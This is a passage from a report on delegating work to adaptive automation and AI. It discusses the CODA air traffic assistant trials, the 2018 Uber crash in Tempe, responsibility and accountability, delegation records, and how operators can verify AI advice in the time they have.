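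They limit the tree to four questions in a row. If every question has two answers, the tree can have at most 2⁴ = 16 endings, so each covers about 46 combinations on average. Each ending also leaves out at least two of the six values. The limit makes the tree easy to read, but the tree can group together situations that a controller would treat differently.

The threshold rules are meant to run during operation, while the tree is mainly for engineers and safety analysts. But Veyrié and colleagues also suggest taking the explanation on the controller's screen from the tree. If the threshold rules made the change, this explanation would describe a different rule, and the screen might give traffic as the reason when task load had crossed the threshold. Displaying the index that crossed the threshold, which CODA can record, would be safer.

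The team also used questionnaires to collect 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about when automation should increase or decrease. These judgements cover at most about 29% of the 729 combinations. They can show where designers and users disagree, which is how Veyrié and colleagues propose to use them.

### What controllers asked for

For an early version of the system, described in *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues assumed for the time being that the controller could not override it, although one of their guidelines called for a way to undo individual actions. The three former controllers they consulted warned that CODA must not interfere with a controller's own plan. They also said that some stress is useful, so CODA should not step in merely because it detects stress. Marsman and colleagues add that CODA should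 never hold more work than the controller could take back if CODA failed. A display would therefore need to show how much work has been delegated in total, as well as who is doing each task.

Later versions drew on three workshops at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight expert controllers, all ENAC instructors with more than 15 years of experience, took part along with three student controllers and two engineering students. The experts wanted to know what CODA was doing with a task it had taken, and to see a symbol on the radar screen next to anything it had changed. A fatigue warning with details available on request was enough for them, and they did not want a continuous display of their own mental state.

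In Proactive-Strong, the prototype gave controllers five seconds to veto a transfer. In the last workshop, participants called this much too short. One comment was that "10 is better, 15 even better".

Five seconds could be too short, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a controller spends half the time on radio exchanges that last eight seconds each. A notice can appear at any moment. The controller turns to it as soon as any current exchange ends, then takes three seconds to read it and press the button. The controller could refuse in time in about 63% of cases with a five-second window, 94% with ten seconds and 100% with 15.

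Longer windows have a drawback too. If CODA takes four tasks a minute, one after another, and each has a 15-second window, a countdown is always running. Grouping related tasks would help, and the interface lets controllers decide on several tasks for the same flight at once.

The controllers also asked to be able to take a task back after the window had closed, as long as CODA had not started on it. This request led to the commit point. Reclaiming a task before that point cancels CODA's action. A controller who reclaims it later becomes the owner again but has to use normal procedures to correct anything already done. For example, if a pilot has already received a wrong code, someone has to send the right one. The card should show whether the commit point has passed, because "take back" cancels the action only before then.

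Participants wanted the timeline to show the past and next five or six minutes, with colours for the modes. They plan about five minutes ahead, and a mode change affects those plans. They found three minutes' notice uncomfortable. A veto window can't replace this preview, because the controller may already have planned to do the task personally by the time the countdown starts.

### Four controllers in a simulator

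In March 2025, the project tested a simplified CODA in Madrid with four controllers from the international federation of controllers' associations. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) reports that this version handed over whole flights instead of individual tasks. At the lower of two levels of autonomy, the controller had to approve each flight. At the higher level, CODA assigned flights automatically, and the controller could take them back. A yellow circle on the radar marked each flight assigned to CODA.

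The test was further from the published design than these levels suggest. According to SESAR 3 JU's *CODA D6.2 Description of the final validation platform* (2025), a second human controller at another console was to play the part of the AI. A simple algorithm would choose when to offer flights, instead of the full set of rules. The simulator was unstable when connected to CODA, so the controller's actions had to be entered separately on a tablet. CODA would propose each transfer two to five minutes before the flight entered the sector, so some proposals could come later than the workshop participants found comfortable.

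Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. Responsibilities were relatively clear to the controllers. Mental workload did not change significantly, although reducing it is a main purpose of the system. Bonelli attributes this to the time needed to learn the system and to controllers having to monitor the flights that the AI was managing. The monitoring is more worrying because practice won't remove the need for it. A yellow circle shows who is managing a flight, but not whether the controller can safely stop watching it.

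The project's website (CODA, 2025) lists workload among the improvements, but it summarises a workshop and two simulations together. Bonelli's null result is more specific evidence about the final simulation.

With only four controllers, both the improvements and the null result are weak evidence. If CODA made no difference and each controller were equally likely to do better or worse by chance, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. A standard comparison of each controller with and without CODA would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about two standard deviations, which is very large, so CODA could reduce workload considerably without the test detecting it. The drop in conflicts is also hard to attribute to the software if a second human was controlling some of the aircraft. The simulation does show that controllers can work with this kind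 of transfer and that monitoring delegated flights may use up the time saved.

The workshops are better evidence, but for the narrower purpose of finding design problems. If a design flaw would bother one controller in four, a group of eight has a 90% chance of including someone who notices it. The chance falls to 44% for a group of two, and only two experts attended the last workshop, where the comments on the veto window and the preview were made. Their figures of 10 to 15 seconds and five minutes are sensible starting points, but developers should set the final values by measuring how long a larger group of controllers takes to respond while busy.

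The mental-state estimates also need more work. Bonelli found predictions of workload and fatigue reasonable, but those of stress and vigilance less accurate. *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller’s Mental States* (2026) reports that simulations with expert controllers only partly validated the model's initial parameters. The confidence gate helps only when the system assigns low confidence to its poor estimates.

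### Evidence from other adaptive systems

The broader evidence is more encouraging than the CODA simulation. O'Hara and Higgins's review for the US nuclear regulator found the gains in performance and understanding described earlier, and also found that adaptive systems work better when they follow the etiquette of a human crew. For example, a considerate colleague waits for a radio call to end before offering help, and clearly says "I have it" when taking over. But the review found relatively few guidelines for the details of such systems, so designers have to decide many of those details themselves.

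A later meta-analysis by Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies published since 2000. It reports each effect in standard deviations, and a positive number means that adaptive automation did better than the alternative.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
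| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

An effect of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation would outperform a randomly chosen person without it about 60% of the time. For workload, the corresponding figure is about 64%. Johnson calls the workload effect large, although 0.5 is conventionally medium.

Johnson gives these averages as approximate and does not list the 35 studies, so other researchers can't check the selection. The comparison groups used either fixed automation or none. If people do better with adaptive automation than by hand, the benefit may come from the automation and not from its ability to adapt. "Safety" mostly means awareness of the situation and responses to simulated failures. Only two studies tested whether people could still do the work by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found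 a slight decline.

Johnson also found that the change brought the largest benefits when the operator's state triggered it, smaller ones when events did, and the smallest and least consistent ones when performance did. People may feel reprimanded when the system takes over after they make a mistake. In one study, participants distrusted a system that changed modes too often or for no clear reason, and wondered whether it was faulty.

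### When the operator makes the change

Operators who move tasks themselves know that a change has happened and usually why. We can't tell from Johnson's averages whether operator control works better, because they combine changes started by the system with changes started by people. But Johnson also describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues that compared the two directly. Under high stress, people who controlled the level of automation used more active strategies and were more confident than people whose system adapted by itself. Automation triggered by poor performance sometimes increased operators' workload, fatigue and anxiety. In a low-stress setting, neither arrangement clearly improved performance on the main task.

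The drawback is that operators may not ask for help when they need it. Miller and Parasuraman's Playbook, which they described in 2007, makes asking quicker. The idea comes from team sports, where a captain can call a play by name because everyone has practised it. An operator of uninhabited aircraft might call "inspect the bridge", and the software would work out which aircraft, route and camera to use. The operator can add limits, such as avoiding the village or using only one aircraft. The software decides the rest and reports if no plan meets the limits.

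More detailed instructions take the operator more work, while shorter ones leave more decisions to the software and make the result harder to predict. The operator can choose a different balance each time. When the operator calls a play, the display can also clearly show what was delegated and within what limits. Plays work less well when something happens that none of them covers, or when the operator is too overloaded to notice that one is needed.

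SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, from the European air traffic research programme, includes a similar arrangement in which the controller decides which aircraft the automation guides. At a higher level of automation, the system runs by itself under supervision and suggests returning to a lower level when it risks leaving the conditions it was designed for.

CODA combines both approaches, since it can start a transfer but the controller can also assign, veto and reclaim tasks. It would also be useful to let controllers set standing instructions in quiet periods, such as "take code changes when more than ten aircraft are in the sector, but never for flights I have marked". The software would then detect when the conditions are met and apply the rule the controller had chosen. The display would have to keep these instructions and their expiry times visible, because a controller coming on shift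 may not know what a colleague delegated an hour ago.

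## Who answers for a delegated task

A display can show who has a task without settling who will answer for it if something goes wrong. Authority is permission to act. Responsibility is the duty to make sure the task is done properly, and accountability is the obligation to explain the outcome and bear the consequences. A person can have all three and still be unable to intervene in practice, because intervening takes information, time and a working control.

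Suppose a ship's collision-avoidance system is authorized to change course without approval. The officer on watch is responsible for keeping clear of other vessels, and the captain, who is asleep, is accountable to the shipowner. One night the radar misses a small fishing boat, and the system announces a turn towards it. A correction must take effect within one minute to avoid the boat. The officer needs 40 seconds to read the display, look outside and spot the boat, and the ship needs another 30 to respond to the wheel. The system had authority, the officer had responsibility and the captain was accountable, but nobody could have prevented the collision. Twenty seconds' more notice would have given the officer a chance to prevent it without changing anyone's formal role.

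### Responsibility without matching authority

In the 1980s, the human factors researcher David Woods described a double bind that arises when a machine effectively makes the decisions but a person remains responsible for the results. The person has to answer for following the machine when it is wrong and for overruling it when it is right.

Feigh and Pritchett later turned this concern into a check on designs. In a 2014 review of how designers divide work between people and machines, they point out that a person who is responsible for a machine's task has to monitor the machine. Designers should count this monitoring as extra work. For example, an officer who is responsible for six automated tasks and checks each one for five seconds a minute spends half of every minute monitoring. The controllers who tested CODA had the same kind of extra work.

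Authority and responsibility cannot be matched exactly, and an exact match is not always desirable. Senior doctors are responsible for work that junior doctors do, and this arrangement can succeed because they can ask questions, set limits and step in. If operators were not responsible for anything the machine did, their authority and responsibility would formally match, but nobody present would have a duty to watch the machine. Formal authority can also achieve very little, as in the best-known fatal crash of a self-driving car, where the safety driver was free to take control at any moment.

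### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as safety driver. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

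Uber required its safety drivers to watch the road and the automation, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Drivers could take control immediately by braking, steering or accelerating. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet, which a second employee in the passenger seat had done until autumn 2017. Uber then combined the two jobs, which let it run more cars.

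| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", then chooses "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", finds her in the car's path and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
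| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. Its design also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers for that situation.

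Uber deliberately added the one-second pause because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. When only very hard braking could prevent a crash, the system waited while it rechecked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over. After the pause, it would brake firmly only if this could still prevent the crash, not just to reduce the impact. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second, with Vasquez as the only remaining safeguard. In effect, the design had returned control to her without an alert. An alert at the start of the pause would have come too late to stop the car, which needed 2.1 seconds even at maximum braking, but it might have made the impact less severe.

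Volvo built the car with its own emergency braking. Uber switched this off during automated driving because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

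The street was lit and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time. Vasquez had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. She told investigators she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

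The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails), Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that an Uber manager had urged executives, five days before the crash, to put a second person back in each car.

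Prosecutors had to decide on legal blame, because the board does not assign it. *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley) reports that one prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and that the same prosecutor recommended that police investigate Vasquez further. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. LAist quotes a prosecutor telling the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber's procedures gave her four jobs, including recording events, although the tablet data suggest that something else distracted her.

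When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator back in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and installed cameras that alert drivers who look away. In Uber's own simulation, its revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash. None of these changes required the driver to understand how the system classified objects.

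### The responsibility gap

Several people could have prevented the crash in Tempe, but some philosophers worry about accidents for which nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which sets out what the machine will do. Someone who accidentally burns down their house with a candle is therefore responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

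A machine that learns during use upsets this arrangement, because it changes its own rules and neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict the result. Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible, because it could not have foreseen or prevented this. He thinks society is unlikely to give up such machines and will therefore have to deal with the responsibility gap.

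The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning in service, although a frozen model can also behave unexpectedly on unfamiliar input. However, developers don't have to foresee each mistake to be responsible for releasing a system without enough protection. Matthias partly allows for this in a note, saying that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a lift without adequate warnings. Nobody at Uber could have predicted the exact sequence of classifications, but people often cross roads away from crosswalks, and Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

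Later philosophers have divided the responsibility gap into several. An accident may leave nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, or nobody with a duty to prevent the next one, and each gap needs a different remedy. For example, insurance can compensate a victim when nobody is at fault, but it doesn't give anyone the job of fixing the machine.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

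One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but operators had to infer how much was left from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. She argues that this drew attention away from the design of the control room and from managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

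Calling someone a moral crumple zone implies that they received more blame than they deserved, so it requires a separate judgement of how much control they had. Elish's cases are also famous accidents, which can't show how often this happens. The NTSB's later findings complicate her opening example, the Tempe crash. An attentive driver would have had time to act, and Vasquez, the driver, was breaking a basic rule of the job. Investigators also found serious failures by Uber, which had put her in the car alone, but only she faced criminal punishment. She probably deserved some of the blame, but blaming her may still have drawn attention away from Uber.

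### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that people have meaningful control of a system only if it meets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people, such as the wish not to hit a pedestrian. The second, tracing, requires that investigators can trace an outcome to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible.

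Neither condition requires a person to operate the controls directly. A well-designed automatic brake may satisfy them better than a driver with one second to react. The Tempe car failed the tracking condition because it did not respond to Herzberg as a person crossing the road.

The tracking condition is hard to apply when reasons conflict, because it doesn't determine which reason should take priority. Uber's one-second pause, for example, served a legitimate purpose, since needless hard braking can cause a crash. The tracing condition may be too easy to meet, because an engineer at headquarters may understand the system perfectly while the operator who has to act does not.

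Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a human overseer is effective only if they can change what happens, know enough about the situation, have control over their own actions and intend to do the job. The first condition rules out "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.

Vasquez could have changed what happened, and she could have learned enough by looking through the windscreen. Her phone use suggests she was not fully committed to the job that night. Self-control is harder to judge, because Sterz and colleagues say that oversight can fail when a job is so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering, and Vasquez had completed the same loop 73 times. Uber had created a job that few people could do well for a whole shift, although this hardly excuses streaming a television show. Sterz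 and colleagues derived their conditions from argument and earlier research, and they don't specify how much knowledge or attention is enough.

### What a delegation record should contain

A record of each delegation can help people judge whether the operator had real control. In the earlier example of boron in a nuclear plant, suppose operators are allowed to let software dilute the boron during a quiet night shift. All the figures are invented. The cooling circuit holds 250,000 litres, so replacing 500 litres with pure water lowers a concentration of 900 parts per million (ppm) by 900 × 500 ÷ 250,000 = 1.8 ppm.

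| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Lower boron from 900 to 891 ppm in five batches of 500 litres, starting at 02:00 |
| Limits | One batch every ten minutes; stop if the two boron sensors differ by more than 5 ppm or power rises faster than planned |
| Grounds | Planned power increase; operator busy with a pump test |
| Approver | Reactor operator, 01:52 |
| Information shown | Both sensor readings, expected power after each batch, and a notice that sensor 2 is due for calibration; on screen for 70 seconds |
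| Commit point | The moment the water valve opens for each batch |
| Conditions for return | Operator's request, any limit reached, or 03:00; an alarm sounds, the valve closes, and no further batch starts until the operator confirms control |
| Later changes | 02:21: shift supervisor raised the sensor limit from 5 to 8 ppm, giving the overdue calibration as the reason; operator notified |

Before the valve opens, the operator can cancel a batch. Afterwards, nobody can take the water back out, so reversing its effect means adding boron, which takes time.

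At 02:20, just before the third batch, the sensors differed by 6 ppm, so the software stopped and returned the task. A minute later, the supervisor raised the limit to 8 ppm so that the work could continue. The whole job is meant to change the concentration by only 9 ppm, so the new limit allows the sensors to disagree by almost that much. An operator who saw only "limit: 8 ppm" might assume they had approved that figure. If they see both limits and the supervisor's reason, they can object before the next batch.

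During the work, the operator needs to see only part of the record: the limits, the next commit point and the conditions for return, with any change highlighted. The grounds and the list of displayed information are more useful to a supervisor or an investigator. That list should contain only what was on the screen, because an operator can't use a warning stored three menus away.

Writing such a record can also expose a bad design before anyone relies on it. A reviewer would have had good reason to reject the entry for Uber's car on returning control in an emergency, which would have read roughly: "The car gives no alert. The driver must notice the hazard and take over within one second."

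### Delegation to AI agents

The same questions arise with AI agents, programs usually built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing software. An agent may pass part of its work to other agents, so the person who started the first one may not know which agent is acting or what it is allowed to do.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes extending the protocols that websites already use for logins, so that an agent carries proof of who delegated to it and what it may do. This proof would identify the approver and the limits, but would not show whether the approver understood them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin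 and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work. All three are design proposals, without experiments on whether people delegate more safely when they use them.

In *Beyond Prompt-to-App*, Kadir, Liow and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which teachers describe an educational app in ordinary language and a series of AI and rule-based stages builds it. They followed six attempts from three accounts at a workshop. The system added requirements for review and data protection, but later stages sometimes made the teaching idea more generic. For instance, a request for an app that questions pupils without giving them answers could end up as an ordinary quiz.

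Two drafts passed the automated package and security check, although another stage flagged possible problems and it was unclear whether the drafts matched the request. Four attempts from one account produced nothing usable, and the system's messages did not explain in terms a teacher would understand what to change. Kadir and colleagues propose that users be able to see which stage made each important change and to challenge it in familiar language. This resembles the entry for later changes in the boron record. The researchers observed the problem with real users but have not tested their solution in a controlled trial.

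In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed people about what they would delegate to AI, collecting about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks. Most people wanted some help from AI, but the average response did not favour full automation for any task. Trust in the AI was the factor most closely related to how much people would delegate. Respondents also rated whether someone would need to be held accountable for a mistake, but these ratings had no statistically significant relationship with how much they would delegate. The survey is weak evidence about today's agents because it had only about ten responses per task and involved no real delegation. Still, people may not think about accountability unprompted when they delegate a task, which is one reason to include it in the record.

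### When a record protects only the organisation

An organisation can also use delegation records mainly to defend itself. If an AI system sends an operator 40 requests an hour and each takes three minutes to check properly, an hour's requests need two hours of checking, so the operator approves most of them unread. The record will contain 40 approvals, each with a name and a time, and after an accident the organisation can point to the person who agreed. Sterz and colleagues report a similar criticism that human oversight in general, even where the law requires it, may merely legitimise flawed systems.

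Some of Uber's changes after the crash could protect the company as well as the public. Uber moved its ban on phones from a longer policy booklet to a separate document that each driver signed. A signature proves that the driver knew the rule, which could help the company in court, but it does little to keep a driver attentive on their 74th loop. A second operator and an alert for drivers who look away are more likely to do that.

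Operators would be worse off without records, though. The car's data showed that Vasquez got no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. Without that data, there might have been only her account and the company's to go on. A fair record also has to cover the organisation's decisions. In Uber's case, it would have included who removed the second operator and why, who approved switching off Volvo's brakes, and how executives responded to the manager's warning. Operators should be able to add objections to the record, and an independent body should hold a copy that the employer can't alter.

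The record should also include how long each request was on screen before the operator approved it. If a proper check takes three minutes but operators usually approve requests in four seconds, the approvals are better evidence of an impossible workload than of anyone's judgement.

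## What the operator can verify in the time available

An operator who approves a request in four seconds has probably not checked it. Whether operators check an answer depends partly on their diligence and partly on how long the check takes, which can range from four seconds to an hour.

Verifying a result is different from understanding the reason for it. Suppose route-planning software predicts that a ship will fit under a bridge at 14:00 because the tide will be low. The skipper can understand this reason, but the ship could still hit the bridge if the software has the wrong mast height. To verify the result, the skipper looks up the clearance at 14:00, which is 40 metres, and compares it with the real mast height, which is 38 metres. This takes less than a minute and requires no knowledge of the software.

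### Explanations that make an answer cheap to check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Their main example is software that says whether a maze has a way through. With only a yes or no, people have to solve the maze themselves or trust the answer. If the software also draws its path, they can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

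Software that is usually wrong can still be useful if a person can check its answers quickly. In another of their examples, software that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, while a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell when the software is right, and sorts the remaining images alone, their accuracy rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

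Fok and Weld also collected 29 results from published experiments and checked whether people with AI advice did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 24 cases, the explanation did not make the answer verifiable. People with advice failed to beat both in 21 of these. They succeeded in the other three, but they also did so when the advice came without an explanation. In all five cases where the explanation made the answer verifiable, people with advice beat both. The pattern is striking, but five cases is a small number, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable.

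Many explanations allow only a partial check. When a path through a maze is offered as proof that the maze can be solved, people can see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have a way through. A path to one of three exits doesn't show which exit is nearest. For that, people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, a controller can quickly confirm that a proposed route avoids other aircraft, which is usually what safety depends on, but not that it is the best route available.

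On this view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful to the model's computation. If software guessed the exit and drew the path afterwards, the path would be just as easy to check. A heatmap on a chest X-ray can be faithful and the doctor still has to make the diagnosis, which may be why heatmaps helped clinicians so little.

### Tests and an objection

In the first of five experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), 340 people chose among a maze's four exits with AI advice that was right 80% of the time. Half of them also saw the suggested path. Seeing the path made people accept wrong advice less often on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side, but made no difference on small and medium ones.

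The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. The path saves little work on a small maze, which is easy to solve without it, but a lot on a large one. In later experiments, people accepted less wrong advice when the path was easier to read or when a correct answer paid more. However, whenever the advice was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who looked could see the error, and few errors in a control room are that easy to see.

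Language models' answers are harder to verify because their explanations are fluent whether or not the answer is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Links to sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often. People were less likely to follow a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

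*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that cues which make checking easier work differently from cues which make an answer look authoritative. A link can do either, depending on whether anyone opens it. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in the experiment opened a source only 22–28% of the time.

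Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the advice. Each of their 208 participants judged eight claims, each with an AI verdict and two documents they could click to open, and 64% opened both documents every time. Participants followed 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% in the groups that saw one, so an explanation may partly replace the check it is supposed to support.

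Every group in this experiment had the documents, so it can't show how many errors the documents helped people catch. Unlike a controller, participants also had five minutes per claim and could choose "do more research" without penalty.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that verifiability is too narrow a standard. An explanation calculated from a model's inputs and output contains no information beyond them, so a perfectly rational person who already had both would gain nothing from it. But it can help real people use information they would otherwise have missed. For example, a note that a model is unreliable on night-time images doesn't verify any answer, but it can prompt someone to rely on their own eyes.

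Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the model did not verify anything, but it raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about seven. A likely reason is that any highlighting made people trust a model that was better at the task than they were. Fok and Weld count the same experiment as a failure, because people using the model did not outperform the model alone.

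The two papers disagree partly because they define success differently. Fok and Weld's standard is more relevant to an operator whose job is to catch the system's errors, because trusting the system more doesn't help with that. But Guo and colleagues are right that information can be valuable without helping anyone verify anything, as with the note about the unusual apartment.

### When a check is worth its cost

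Operators can't check everything, and it wouldn't always make sense to try. A check pays when:

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of checking

Suppose an air traffic controller receives 30 proposals an hour from an assistant, and each takes 12 seconds to check. Checking them all takes six minutes, a tenth of the controller's time. If 2% of proposals are wrong and a check catches 60% of the errors, one check prevents 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 errors on average. Checking saves time only if an uncaught error would add more than 12 ÷ 0.012 = 1,000 seconds of work, or about 17 minutes.

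Errors differ greatly in what they cost. The figures below are invented, and they express every loss as an equivalent amount of working time.

| Proposal | Number per hour | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Loss | Average saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a radar code | 20 | 1% | 90% | 2 minutes | 1.1 seconds |
| Assign a standard arrival route | 6 | 2% | 60% | 10 minutes | 7.2 seconds |
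| Change speed to smooth traffic | 3 | 2% | 60% | 30 minutes | 21.6 seconds |
| Climb through another aircraft's level | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 100 hours | 18 minutes |

A 12-second check is worth the time only for the speed changes and the climb. Checking those four proposals takes 48 seconds an hour. Leaving the other 26 unchecked saves the controller 312 seconds and loses about 65 seconds to errors. The climb has the lowest chance of error in the table but is by far the most important to check.

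A better display can make checking worthwhile. If the screen put the proposed arrival route beside the one in the flight plan, a check might take four seconds instead of 12, which is less than the 7.2 seconds it saves. But checks also make people refuse correct proposals. If the controller wrongly refused 5% of the good routes, and each refusal wasted a minute, this would add an average of 0.98 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.9 seconds per check, reducing the net saving to about 0.3 seconds.

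The hourly average also doesn't show how busy the operator gets at peak moments. If ten proposals arrived within two minutes, checking them all at 12 seconds each would take the whole two minutes. Time also matters more at these moments, because checking a proposal may delay an urgent instruction. If each second counted double, checking a speed change would take the equivalent of 24 seconds and would no longer be worthwhile.

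Controllers can't do these calculations at work, and they seldom know the error rates. Their employer should use tests and records to work out which proposals need a check, and tell the controllers. Controllers do the checking but passengers bear most of the loss from a missed error, which is another reason not to leave the choice to individuals under pressure. A controller who skips a check under such a policy has not necessarily made a mistake, even if the proposal turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld similarly recommend judging reliance on AI by the strategy rather than the outcome of one case.

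Checking a few of the low-stakes proposals at random is still worthwhile, because the error rate can change. If a fault made half of all code changes wrong, a controller who checked one an hour, with a 90% chance of spotting any error in it, would find the fault after about two hours on average.

### Dividing the checks

Most of the assistant's proposals would reach traffic without a check by the controller. Something or someone else has to verify them.

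| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Failures in the conditions tested | Failures in conditions nobody tried |
| Automatic monitor during use | A measured limit about to be crossed | Hazards it does not measure, and faults in its own sensors |
| Check at delegation | Wrong facts, limits or permissions | Changes after the hand-over |
| Check on the result | Effects that differ from the plan | Harm done before the result appears, and errors that look right |

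Testing can cover thousands of cases without putting anyone at risk, but it cannot easily show that failures are very rare. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. Test results also apply only to the version and conditions tested, so an update can make them out of date.

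### Examining software like a trainee controller

A test also needs a standard for good performance. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) propose using the standard that already exists for human controllers. They work with NATS, the company that provides most air traffic control in the UK, and adapted the simulator exercises from its five-month basic course for new controllers.

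The software practises on about 30 exercises and is then tested on three 30-minute simulations that it has not seen. Instructors watch, grade each competency on a four-point scale and write reports that justify the grades. A certified assessor then decides whether the software is satisfactory in safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. It has to pass all four. Human trainees are also graded on communication and on human factors such as resilience after a mistake, but the researchers left these out for now.

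They examined two prototypes. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths by optimisation.

| Examination | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

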